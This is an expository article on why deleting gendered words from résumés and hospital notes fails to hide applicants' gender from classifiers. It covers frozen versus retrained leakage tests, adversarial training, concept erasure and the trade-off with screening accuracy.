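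Removing hobbies left the AUROC unchanged to two decimal places. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They took 100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models inferred gender from these résumés with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98, and removing the hobbies and activities made this much harder. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues gave every candidate stereotyped interests, such as building custom PCs or baking pastries, and left few other clues to gender. Real applicants to technology firms may list no hobbies at all. Parasurama and Sedoc also removed only the hobbies on the Wikipedia list, which missed some, including "ballet".

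Switching from the word-count model to BigBird raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82 on the same text, recovering 0.07 of the 0.10 lost through the hand-made removals. BigBird can use the order and context of words, which the word-count model ignores. It's also practical for long texts. A standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares every token with every other one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. BigBird compares most tokens only with their neighbours, a few random tokens and a few that are linked to every token in the text.

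In the 2021 version, a similar network called Longformer reached 0.80 after nearly the same removals. It's therefore safer to treat 0.82 as one model's result than as a measure of all the gender information in the résumés. BigBird was trained with only two passes through the data on two graphics processors, and a newer or more thoroughly trained model might detect more.

The final AUROC, 0.54, is slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In a test with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, for example, chance would typically move a guessing classifier's AUROC by only about 0.004. The paper's conclusion attributes perfect concealment to experiment 11, but in the results table that experiment has an AUROC of 0.76. The 0.54 belongs to experiment 15, the removal of 40,000 words. This is probably a numbering mistake, but it attributes the strongest concealment to a much milder removal.

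### What the predictive words were

Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP values from BigBird to find the words to remove. The words most predictive of gender include "ballet" and "scout", which an employer could delete without losing much. They also include "mechanical" and "pediatric". "Mechanical" may be the only word separating a mechanical engineer from an electrical one, and "pediatric" could matter to a company that makes software for children's hospitals.

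Others were omissions from the hand-made list, such as "his", which was in the 2021 list but not the final one. A more careful short list could therefore have caught some of the leakage that the large lexicon removed.

Other clues are harder to anticipate. In the interview, Parasurama says women use more words about emotions and attitudes, such as "warmly" and "closely", while men use more words that present them as active and in control. Women are also much less likely to put their address on a résumé, so even a placeholder for an address can suggest the applicant is a man.

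A list of 40,000 words must include a lot of ordinary professional vocabulary as well as hobbies, pronouns and family terms. BigBird's standard vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if the deleted words are entries in that vocabulary, the largest removal eliminates about four-fifths of it. Each résumé may lose a smaller share of its text, since a few common tokens make up much of any text.

### Why debiased word embeddings hardly helped

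Parasurama and Sedoc also tested a method that leaves the words in place and changes how the computer represents them. A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They used Google's Word2Vec embeddings and a version of them that Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased in 2016.

The debiasing method assumes that gender corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. Comparing pairs such as "he" and "she" gives an estimate of that direction, g, scaled to length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, the method then subtracts the part of its vector v that lies along g:

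v′ = v − (v · g)g.

In a made-up example with only two numbers per word, let g be (1, 0) and let the vector v for "receptionist" be (−0.3, 0.8). The dot product v · g is −0.3, and subtracting (v · g)g from v gives (0, 0.8). The word keeps its other associations but has no component along the gender direction.

The leakage classifier's AUROC was 0.68 with the original embeddings and 0.67 with the debiased ones. Even the original embeddings scored well below the word-count model's 0.75, probably because a vector for a whole résumé loses distinctions between words that a word-count model keeps. Without the original embeddings for comparison, a company could easily mistake that loss of detail for the effect of debiasing.

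The method failed because a word can predict the writer's gender without having a masculine or feminine meaning. In the 2021 version, Parasurama and Sedoc checked this directly. They defined the gender direction of a word t as

g(t) = cos(man, t) − cos(woman, t),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. A positive value means that the word is closer to "man" than to "woman". They then compared these values with the words' SHAP values. The two were related, but so weakly that one accounted for only 3.8% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.038).

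For example, the word "married" is more common in men's résumés in this dataset. Moving it to a neutral position in the embedding space doesn't change who writes it, so the classifier can still learn that a résumé containing the word's new vector is more likely to be a man's.

### What removal cost the screening model

To find out what an employer would lose by deleting the words, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict callbacks. Its input was a single text that gave details of the vacancy, then the résumé. An example in the paper lists the company, a location in San Francisco, skills such as Python, SQL and debugging, the type of employment and the source of the application. The résumé that follows belongs to a fictional John Doe and lists a computer science degree, an internship and a few programming tools.

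Including the vacancy allows the model to treat the same qualification differently from job to job, so it can learn that Python matters when the vacancy requires it. The model can also learn patterns that have nothing to do with the applicant, such as one company calling back more people than another. These patterns improve predictions across the whole data set but don't help it choose between two applicants for the same job.

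Parasurama and Sedoc plotted screening performance against leakage as they removed more words. They report no loss of performance until leakage falls to about 0.7, close to the 0.72 measured after removing 10,000 words. Below that, performance declines, and the screening model is useless by the time gender is almost perfectly concealed.

Based on these figures, an employer could delete thousands of gender-predictive words without making the screener worse at predicting callbacks, but could not hide gender completely and still have a working screener. The first result is encouraging, but gender can still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.7, which is well above guessing. A screener that predicts past callbacks as well as before may also have kept the recruiters' bias. The curve doesn't show the callback rates the model would give men and women.

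### Two models that were not retrained

After deleting the 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 words, Parasurama and Sedoc ran the shortened résumés through the BigBird gender classifier they had already trained on the longer ones, instead of training a new one. This choice affects both axes of the curve and makes the experiment a *frozen test* of leakage. In a *retrained test*, researchers train a new classifier on the text after removal, so that it can learn to use the remaining clues.

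A small invented example shows how much the frozen and retrained classifiers' scores can differ. Of 100 women and 100 men, 40 of the women mention both "ballet" and "dance", and nobody else mentions either. A classifier that puts all its weight on "ballet" ranks those 40 women above every man and can only guess about the other 60, so its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If "ballet" is deleted, the frozen classifier gives everyone the same score and its AUROC drops to 0.50. A retrained classifier moves the weight to "dance" and gets 0.70 again. The frozen test makes the deletion look completely effective, even though a retrained classifier can still predict gender as well as before.

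The problem is more serious here because the researchers used SHAP values from BigBird to remove the words it relied on most, then used the same model to check what was left. BigBird had also learned from text with most of its sentences intact, so it might rank people badly when given fragments, even where useful clues remained. The values of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.54 are therefore best read as minimum estimates of leakage. The 0.82 is more reliable, since BigBird had trained on text without the names, gendered words and listed hobbies. Alexander and colleagues did retrain their models after masking a much smaller set of words, and the models still detected some gender information.

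Parasurama and Sedoc also appear to have trained the screening model on fuller résumés and tested it only on the stripped ones. Here the error probably runs the other way, making removal seem to hurt screening more than it has to. Suppose a vacancy calls for a mechanical engineer, and the screener has learned to rely on the word "mechanical". If the word is removed and the screener isn't retrained, it loses that clue, whereas a retrained screener could learn to rely more on the name of a design program that mechanical engineers use.

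Retraining would probably raise both leakage and screening performance after each removal. The published curve doesn't show which would rise more, so we can't tell whether the trade-off would look better or worse. It does give fairly good evidence that removing about 10,000 words need not hurt screening, because if a frozen screener lost nothing, a retrained one should do at least as well. It is less clear how much gender information the removal hid. If a new classifier could reach, say, 0.78 when predicting gender from the same text, the employer would have lost no screening performance but hidden much less gender information than the curve suggests.

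The results at the other end of the curve, where 40,000 words are removed, are weaker evidence. A frozen screener may fail there partly because the text no longer resembles anything in its training data. If the deletions left the vacancy details alone, a retrained model could also have drawn on the company and the source of the application. Parasurama says a referral is the best way to improve one's chance of an interview, so the source could be quite informative. Deleting so much vocabulary probably still does real damage, but the experiment doesn't separate that damage from the effect of unfamiliar input.

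An employer using word removal would normally train the screener on stripped résumés. The frozen screener keeps its old weights, as in the calculations for Anna, so the curve can't show whether a retrained screener would learn new proxies for gender.

### Later work

Other researchers have since tested parts of this experiment, but on fewer or artificial texts and without removing anywhere near 40,000 words. The closest check on human-written CVs comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained new classifiers after removing all named entities, such as people, organisations and places. Logistic regression still scored 0.66 on the set balanced by occupation, the same as before the removal. The remaining clues included "child", "assist" and "attitude" for women and "supervise" and "technology" for men. These resemble the job-related words in Parasurama and Sedoc's list, even though the CVs came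 from 16 occupations, not just applicants to technology firms. Some of the words probably reflect rank, because women in the sample tended to hold more junior jobs than men in the same occupation.

A much larger collection of résumés supports the same conclusion. In *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 6.9 million résumés from Chinese job applicants and found substantial differences between men's and women's. For example, women tended to write shorter résumés with longer sentences, which a lexicon of individual words doesn't capture.

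Leininger and colleagues used the same general type of classifier as in the upper part of the table. On their German résumés, its AUROC was 0.92 for text from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for text from Qwen 3 8B, a smaller open model. The Qwen figure equals that for American résumés written by people. The languages and designs differ too much for a close comparison, but résumés written by a language model can evidently reveal at least as much about gender as those written by people.

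In a separate conference paper, *Gendered Language in Resumes* (2021), Parasurama and Sedoc studied how recruiters respond to gendered writing. They trained a model to predict gender from 330,000 matched résumés and calculated how far each applicant's résumé departed from what was typical for their gender. Women whose résumés resembled men's were less likely to get a callback, but they found no such effect for men whose résumés resembled women's. This complicates the simplest account of biased training data, in which recruiters penalise feminine words. Parasurama adds on his research page that standard dictionaries of word categories underestimate the effect, which is another reason to doubt short hand-made lists.

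The same page describes a follow-up project with Sedoc, *Designing Fair Resume Screening Algorithms*. One of its two methods repeatedly removes gender-predictive features while trying to preserve job-relevant ones. The other, adversarial debiasing, trains a screener to predict hiring outcomes well but gender badly. According to the preliminary results, the methods can "fully eliminate bias" with a small loss of accuracy. This is a much better result than the 2022 curve shows, where near-complete concealment of gender ruins the screener. Both results could be right if "bias" means unequal decisions, which might disappear even while the text still reveals gender. The page gives no figures to check this.

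Parasurama has since studied an approach that uses applicants' gender openly instead of trying to hide it. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, use nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms to examine rules that require equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist. They find that equal shortlists do little for the diversity of hires when the algorithm's screening criteria closely match the hiring manager's. In simulations, more women were hired when the algorithm also selected for candidates whom the manager was likely to overlook but who were still competitive by the manager's criteria.

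## Why gender can still be read from the words that remain

Deleting a word removes one clue to gender, but a classifier trained afterwards can use any clue that is left. These may be hundreds of words that men and women use at slightly different rates or, in some texts, two or three strong clues that were missing from the list of words to delete. A developer can only find out how much gender information is left by properly training a new classifier to predict gender from the shortened text.

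### Frozen and retrained tests

Both tests need texts with gender labels, divided into a training part and a test part, and a lexicon. In a frozen test, the developer:

1. trains a leakage classifier on the original training texts;
2. deletes the lexicon from the test texts;
3. scores the old classifier on the shortened test texts.

In a retrained test, the developer:

1. deletes the lexicon from all the texts;
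2. trains a new leakage classifier on the shortened training texts;
3. scores the new classifier on the shortened test texts.

As in the example of "ballet" and "dance", a classifier can ignore a useful clue while it relies on another. If the developer deletes the clue it relies on, only a newly trained classifier will learn to use the ignored one.

A screener trained on stripped résumés learns from the same kind of text as the new classifier, but it is trained to predict callbacks instead of gender. The new classifier's score is therefore evidence of what a new screener could learn about gender, although the screener will learn only the part that helps predict callbacks.

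The frozen test is still useful to a company that has bought a finished screener and can edit only the text that goes into it, because the company needs to know how that particular model responds. The test also lets a developer try many lexicons without training anything. But a low score in a frozen test is weak evidence of how the next model will respond.

A retrained test can understate leakage too, if the new classifier is too simple or trains too briefly.

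### Twenty words in 1,300 hospital notes

Minot and colleagues ran into the problem of brief training with n2c2, a small set of about 1,300 hospital documents. It came without gender labels, so they made their own for each patient's gender. They deleted 20 obviously gendered words, which they picked by hand. The published list has only 18, in nine pairs, including "her" and "his", "woman" and "man", "Mrs" and "him", and "lady" and "gentleman".

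They then trained two neural networks, BERT and Clinical BERT, to predict gender. BERT is a language model that learned from general text, and Clinical BERT is a version trained further on medical text. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model | Full text, 1 epoch | 20 words deleted, 1 epoch | 20 words deleted, 10 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
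| BERT | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The words left after deletion still carry information about gender, but BERT needs more training to learn it. After one epoch on the shortened notes, both models do no better than guessing, but after ten epochs BERT recovers nearly all of its original score.

One epoch is very little training on a set this small. The models adjusted their weights once every 48 notes, so an epoch would allow only about 27 adjustments even if it covered the whole collection. That was enough to learn that "she" means a woman, but apparently not to learn weaker clues.

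Minot and colleagues give no ten-epoch score for the full text to compare with the 0.88. The collection also follows patients over time, with several notes for the same person. If one patient's notes ended up in both the training and the test data, a model trained for longer could have learned to recognise patients as well as gender. Even so, a developer who stopped after one epoch would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

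It isn't clear why Clinical BERT recovered less. Gender may be less prominent in its internal representations. Minot and colleagues assigned each note the gender of the most similar other note, without any training on gender. The MCC was 0.69 using BERT to measure similarity and 0.44 using Clinical BERT. But these are single figures from a small collection, and chance could account for part of the difference.

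Many gendered words remain because the 20 removed words include none for spouses, body parts or drugs. In MIMIC-III, the much larger set of intensive-care records, one ranking of gendered words begins with "wife", "m", "f", "husband", "prostate" and "breast". Flomax, a drug prescribed for prostate inflammation and kidney stones, ranks 11th. A list based on word meanings would probably miss it, since BERT's word vectors rank it 10,891st. The same vectors rank "grandmother" fourth, but it ranks only about 3,500th in the notes because patients of either gender have grandmothers.

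A word list built from the data worked better. Deleting the 268 words with the largest rank-turbulence divergence lowered the gender MCC on MIMIC-III from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Given the n2c2 result, the 0.2 may be too low. If the MIMIC-III classifiers also trained only briefly, longer training might have recovered more information about gender.

### How weak clues add up

Removing every word that strongly predicts gender still leaves many words that men and women use at slightly different rates. A short calculation shows how much these words can reveal about gender when combined.

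Suppose there are n such words, and 55% of women and 45% of men use each one. Suppose also that the words are independent within each group, so a woman who uses one is no more likely than other women to use the next. The classifier counts how many of the n words a text contains.

Women use 0.55n of the words on average and men use 0.45n, a difference of 0.1n. Within each group, the count has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.5√n. The separation between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

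0.1n / 0.5√n = 0.2√n.

The difference between the averages grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with its square root. To get the AUROC, take a random woman and a random man. The difference between their two counts varies √2 times as much as a single count does, so the chance that the woman's count is higher is

AUROC ≈ Φ(0.2√n / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. One word alone gives an AUROC of 0.55, which is hardly better than guessing. With 25 words it is 0.76, and with 100 it is 0.92.

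The same square root limits how much deletion helps. If a developer finds and deletes 50 of the 100 words, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.84. Deleting 75 leaves it at 0.76, and getting it below 0.6 requires deleting 97.

Words that predict gender only weakly are also hard to find. Suppose 52% of women and 48% of men use a word. In a sample of 1,000 résumés from each group, its typical z-score is 1.8, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. If there were 625 such words, some would exceed the threshold by chance, but about 350 would fall below it and stay in the text. Together, those 350 words would predict gender with an AUROC of about 0.86.

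The formula treats each word's gender lean as known. A real classifier has to learn it from examples, and a few hundred texts are too few to learn it for hundreds of weakly predictive words. More data or longer training can therefore raise measured leakage even though the text stays the same.

Words are not independent in practice. Someone who mentions one dance class is more likely to mention another, and some people simply write more. Suppose every pair of words has the same correlation, ρ, within each group. The n words are then worth only

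n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table gives the approximate AUROC for three levels of correlation.

| Number of words | Independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 400 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between words, no number of words can predict gender better than ten independent ones, and the AUROC never exceeds 0.67. The independent column is therefore a best case for the classifier. But correlation also makes deletion less effective, because the remaining words carry much of the same information as the deleted ones. In the last column, deleting 75 of 100 words lowers the AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.65.

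The American résumés seem to contain many weak clues to gender rather than a few strong ones. When Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the 100 words that best predicted gender, BigBird's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.81, and deleting 1,000 lowered it to 0.78. This was a frozen test, which tends to overstate how well deletion works.

### Clues that are not words

Some clues to gender lie in how words combine, so no list of individual words can include them. In an extreme invented example, half of the women and half of the men use "team", and half of each group use "led". But women use either both words or neither, while men use exactly one. Each word is equally common in both groups, so the difference in proportions, the log-odds ratio and the z-score are all zero. A network that uses the two words together could still identify everyone's gender correctly.

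Word order works in a similar way. Elazar and Goldberg tested which part of their network carried information about a Twitter user's race. The network turned each word into a vector and then read the vectors in sequence. They swapped these parts between a network that leaked a lot of information about race and one that leaked less. A new classifier recovered race 59.3% of the time when the word vectors came from the leakier network and the sequence reader came from the other, and 67.8% of the time when the sources were reversed. Most of the leakage seems to have come from the way the network combined words, though the individual words contributed too.

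In some of the tweets that nearly every classifier got right, the clue was a single token such as "Naw". In others, it was the grammar, as in "Going over Bae house", which leaves out "to" and the possessive ending. Using a lexicon to delete "Bae" would not remove the clue left by the missing "to".

A model can also infer a deleted word from its context. In "the patient arrived with [blank] husband", the missing word is probably "her". BERT is well suited to this because its original training consisted largely of predicting hidden words from the words around them. Deleting "he" from a note about a patient's prostate also does little to hide the patient's gender if "prostate" remains.

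Style and length are also clues to gender. Minot and colleagues cite a study in which female medical students expressed more emotion in their reflective writing and male students wrote less. They also cite work showing that grammar-analysis programs trained on women's writing handled both men's and women's sentences well, while those trained on men's writing did poorly on women's. That result suggests differences in sentence structure that would remain after gender-predictive words are removed.

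These clues matter more in some collections than in others. They may explain part of BigBird's advantage over word counts on the American résumés, though BigBird may also have made better use of single words. Leininger and colleagues found no notable difference in length between the German résumés that language models wrote for men and those they wrote for women.

### Training a network to hide gender

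If deleting words leaves too many clues, a developer can keep the text unchanged and try to remove gender from the network's internal representations. Elazar and Goldberg tested *adversarial training*, the best-known way of doing this.

Their network had three parts. An encoder turned a tweet into a list of numbers. A task classifier used those numbers for the main job, such as predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary used the same numbers to predict a protected attribute. The adversary trained to reduce its own error, while the encoder and the task classifier trained to minimise

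task error − λ × adversary's error,

where λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts. The encoder therefore learned to produce numbers that were useful for the task and useless to the adversary.

The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, and stayed there, so by this measure the method worked. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data.

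| Main task | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive or negative tweet | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training hid some of the information about race but very little about gender. An engineer who relied on the adversary's score would have believed that none of this information was left.

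The gap may arise because the adversary and the encoder train at the same time. The encoder only has to fool the current version of one adversary, and it can change how it represents gender each time that adversary catches up. The attacker starts training after the encoder has stopped changing, so the encoder can't adapt to it. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had merely memorised how to remove the attributes from its training tweets. Attackers could recover the attributes from those tweets as well, so it had not.

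They tried to make the adversary stronger. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy for gender to 54.1%, and using one very large adversary reduced it to 55.4%. With ten adversaries, the network could no longer learn its main task. The best setting for one attribute was often a poor one for another, and no setting removed all leakage. They advise developers to check the adversary's score with a separate attacker, preferably on new data, rather than trust it.

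The advice about new data also applied to their own results. The gender labels covered only 436 Twitter accounts, with up to 1,000 tweets each. A random split would put tweets by the same person in both the training and test data, so an attacker could do well partly by recognising individuals or their topics. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). After adversarial training, the attacker was right about gender 53.7% of the time on tweets from the same collection by people absent from the training data. It was right 52.6% of the time on tweets by 100 other people, and between 48% and 50% of the time on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media.

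Even without adversarial training, the attacker scored no more than 51.6% on the new collections, so the network apparently contained very little general information about gender. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 raters the tweets that the attackers classified most confidently, and the raters couldn't tell which ones men had written.

This is a serious correction to the gender and age figures in the table, but Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and the warning about the adversary's score still holds. Their attacker learned from tweets and failed on hotel reviews, which is a kind of frozen test. A new attacker trained on the reviews might do better.

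For a résumé screener, the most relevant test lies between these two. A company trains the screener on past applicants and uses it on later ones, so it should retrain the leakage classifier on stripped résumés and then score it on people who applied afterwards. That score won't count gender clues that work only for the earlier applicants, which can't do much harm to later ones.

### Later attempts to erase gender

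Methods for erasing protected attributes from a network's internal representations have improved. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, describes adversarial training as too unstable to be practical in its setting and later methods as better at handling leakage.

One such method uses projection. It trains a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers as logistic regression does, to predict gender. It then removes the direction in the data that the classifier relied on, and repeats the process until linear classifiers fail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that this protects only against linear classifiers. In the example of "team" and "led", a linear classifier would fail before any erasure, so the method would remove nothing, and a nonlinear network could still identify everyone's gender.

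Newer methods also try to keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of the numbers representing the text, not just their average, the same for each group. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier nonlinear methods on the online biographies from *Bias in Bios* and found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover gender, even with methods that retrained the language model itself.

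Their own method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the numbers and the attribute are independent. It works in small steps, each designed to preserve the information needed for the main task. They report that it withstood nonlinear attackers and kept more task information than earlier methods at every level of erasure. Less task information was lost with more capable language models, which seem to keep gender and occupation further apart in their internal numbers.

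In other kinds of data, attempts to hide an attribute have left some of it recoverable. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to hide attributes such as sex and race in tables of personal data and chest X-rays. They trained five different attackers on each result and reported the highest score, which would be a sensible precaution for word removal too. The best erasure left AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tables. On the X-rays, it lowered the AUROC from 0.98, but the score stayed above 0.6. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern that Elazar and Goldberg found. Adversarial training weakened the signal, but a separate logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered a considerable part of it.

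None of these methods produces a cleaned text that a person can read. A recruiter or an auditor can look at a list of deleted words and object to one of them, but doing this is much harder when the change is to several hundred unlabelled numbers.

### Strong clues that the list missed

The German résumés show another way word removal can fail. Leininger and colleagues combined 30 real, anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish, and set every applicant's age at 40. Each language model then wrote 1,200 résumés, one for each combination. Because each profile appeared equally often with male and female names, the applicants' qualifications could not reveal gender, and any systematic difference had to come from how the model responded to the name.

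Next, they removed the personal data section and any names elsewhere in the text, and neutralised gendered word endings, so *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They then trained new classifiers on the neutralised text. They kept all résumés based on the same profile on the same side of the train-test split, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising a profile.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUROC for gender | Accuracy | Average number of words used |
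| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (ChatGPT) | 0.900 | 82.5% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 87.7% | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 67.0% | 11.0 |

These are averages over 30 splits of the data. *Fachkraft*, the neutral word for a specialist that pointed to women in GPT-4o-mini's résumés, was also the strongest clue in the other two sets. German grammar may explain this. A model writing about a man can use the common masculine word *Fachmann*, but for a woman it may use the neutral *Fachkraft* instead of the rarer feminine *Fachfrau*. The neutral word would then indicate a woman. In Qwen's résumés, "sport" and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented) also pointed to men, though more weakly.

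A standard list of gendered language would not have helped. Leininger and colleagues counted words from published German lists of assertive, stereotypically masculine terms and cooperative, stereotypically feminine ones, and found no consistent difference between the résumés for men and for women.

The same procedure found almost no signal for ethnicity, with AUROCs of 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B and 0.54 for Gemini. This makes the gender result more convincing, since a method that picked up chance patterns should have found them for ethnicity too. Larger models did not consistently leak more gender information. Among the Qwen models, the AUROC for gender was 0.68 with 4 billion parameters, 0.75 with 8 billion and 0.69 with 14 billion.

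The study used only word counts, so a classifier that also uses context might find more signs of gender. It also used the same 40 names in training and testing, so some of the signal could be specific to those names rather than to gender in general. This is unlikely to explain most of the signal, given how consistent a word like *Fachkraft* is. Real applicants who edit a model's draft may weaken the pattern or add other clues.

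The repair is far easier here than for the American résumés. Suppose a certain word appears in 90% of women's texts and 10% of men's. That word alone predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.90, and deleting it lowers the AUROC to 0.50 if there are no other clues. Reaching 0.90 with words that each appear in 55% of women's texts and 45% of men's takes about 82 independent words, and deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. The developer can fix the first case by merging a few synonyms, with little loss, but fixing the second requires deleting a large part of the vocabulary.

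A developer can tell the two cases apart by deleting the few strongest words and repeating the retrained test. If the score drops sharply, the list was just incomplete. If it barely changes, the clues are spread over many words, or the deleted words had close substitutes. The hospital notes are probably a mix of the two cases, with strong clues such as "husband" and "prostate" and many weak ones.

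A word list can also go out of date when applicants switch to a different language model. A list built from GPT-4o-mini's résumés would not include *Profi*, a word that predicts male gender in Gemini's résumés.

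## Why accuracy falls when job-relevant words are removed

Some words that predict gender also describe what an applicant can do. Removing "ballet" from applications for programming jobs loses nothing useful, but removing "pediatric" from applications to a children's hospital may make suitable people harder to find. A better lexicon can avoid only part of the loss in accuracy, because men and women are not spread evenly across jobs, so a correct prediction of someone's job is itself a clue to their gender.

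### Two scores for every word

A gender score ranks words for deletion but doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier will lose with each one. To estimate that, the developer needs a second score for how well each word predicts the right answer to the task. The same formulas work for both scores. With the log-odds ratio, for example, the developer gets a task score by comparing résumés that led to callbacks with those that didn't, instead of comparing women's résumés with men's. Each word can be high or low on either score, which sorts the vocabulary into four groups.

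| | Hardly predicts the task | Predicts the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hardly predicts gender** | "references": makes little difference either way | "sql": keep |
| **Predicts gender** | "ballet": delete | "pediatric": deleting it hides gender but costs accuracy |

As with "receptionist", a word's place in the table can change with the vacancy. "Forklift" is a qualification for a warehouse job but belongs with "ballet" for a programming job, and "secretarial" matters much more for an office manager than for an electrician. In a children's hospital, "pediatric" is relevant to nearly every job, including software jobs, so deleting it would reduce accuracy for almost any vacancy there.

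The task score can also be misleading. In the earlier example of biased callbacks, "ballet" predicted rejection even though the recruiters ignored it, so a developer using a simple task score would class the word as relevant to the job. The developer can avoid this by calculating the score separately for each gender. Among the women, the callback rate is 40% with or without "ballet", so the score drops to zero. This correction fails if recruiters penalise the word itself.

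Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, use two scores of this kind inside a neural network. They divide the numbers that represent a biography into 20 components and measure how much the predictions of gender and occupation vary when each component changes. These are three of the components they found in RoBERTa, with the ratio of the two scores added.

| Main content of the component | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Ratio |
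| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns such as "he" and "she" | 32% | 5% | 6.4 |
| Jobs with an uneven gender mix, such as dietitian and software engineer | 16% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Professors, a common and fairly balanced job | 12% | 33% | 0.4 |

Jourdan and colleagues remove components in order of this ratio, so they remove the pronouns first and keep the professors. A developer could rank words the same way, but would also need to set a minimum gender score, because a word that barely predicts gender can still have a very high ratio if it predicts the task even less. The ratio is not a good guide to whether to remove the middle row, and Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that some components mix gender and task information too closely to separate. They also argue that no model can recover what they have removed. That is true of the removed components, but the ones they keep can still carry some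 gender information, as the last row shows.

### Why the first deletions cost little

A developer who removes words in order of how strongly they predict gender starts with pronouns, family terms and the names of single-sex clubs. Few of these help with the classifier's task. Further down the list, each word reveals less about gender, and more of the words are ordinary professional vocabulary. Hiding the same amount of gender information then takes more deletions, and each deletion is more likely to reduce accuracy.

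Accuracy also falls slowly at first, then faster, when several words indicate the same experience. Suppose each person with experience in children's medicine has a 70% chance of using each of the words "pediatric", "neonatal" and "childhood", independently of the others. A retrained screener can identify the 97% who use at least one of them. Deleting "pediatric" lowers that share to 91%, deleting "neonatal" as well lowers it to 70%, and deleting all three lowers it to zero.

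The same overlap keeps information about gender in the text. If all three words are associated with women, deleting only "pediatric" barely lowers the screener's accuracy, but it also hides little about gender because the other two words remain. Deleting "ballet" does little harm to accuracy because the screener never needed that word.

The shape of the trade-off curve for the American résumés fits this reasoning. Accuracy does not fall until leakage drops to about 0.7, and it collapses at the end of the curve. The exact turning point is uncertain because the curve is based on two frozen models.

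### The leakage floor

Suppose that someone knows each person's correct answer to the task, such as their occupation, and nothing else. The best way to guess a person's gender is to name the more common gender in that occupation. The expected accuracy of this guess is

Σ P(y) × max P(g | y).

P(y) is the share of people whose correct answer is y, and P(g | y) is the share of gender g among them. The maximum is the share of the more common gender, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

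If the task label can be predicted perfectly from a text, a leakage classifier can predict that label and then guess gender from it. The best leakage classifier must therefore reach at least the accuracy given by the formula. This minimum is the *leakage floor*, and no lexicon can reduce leakage below it without causing errors in the task.

Suppose two jobs are equally common, and one is 80% male and the other 20% male. Guessing gender from the job alone is then correct 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80 of the time, compared with 0.50 for guessing without any text. This 0.80 is the floor on how accurately gender can be predicted from text that still reveals the job. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80 and an MCC of 0.60.

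When most people are of one gender, accuracy can hide the floor that jobs set on how predictable gender is. If two equally common jobs are 90% and 60% male, the best guess is "man" for everyone, so knowing the job leaves accuracy at 75%, the share of men overall. But men are more likely than women to be in the first job, and ranking people by their job's share of men gives an AUROC of 0.70.

For the 28 occupations in the *Bias in Bios* biographies, Jourdan and colleagues put the floor for gender prediction at 62% accuracy. They also trained RoBERTa to predict gender from the biographies. It was right about 99% of the time on the original text and 90% after they replaced names, pronouns and other explicit indicators. In principle, a developer could hide enough of the remaining gender information to lower accuracy from 90% to 62% without causing any mistakes about occupation. But the words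 that account for those 28 points may also be the ones a model needs to recognise the occupation.

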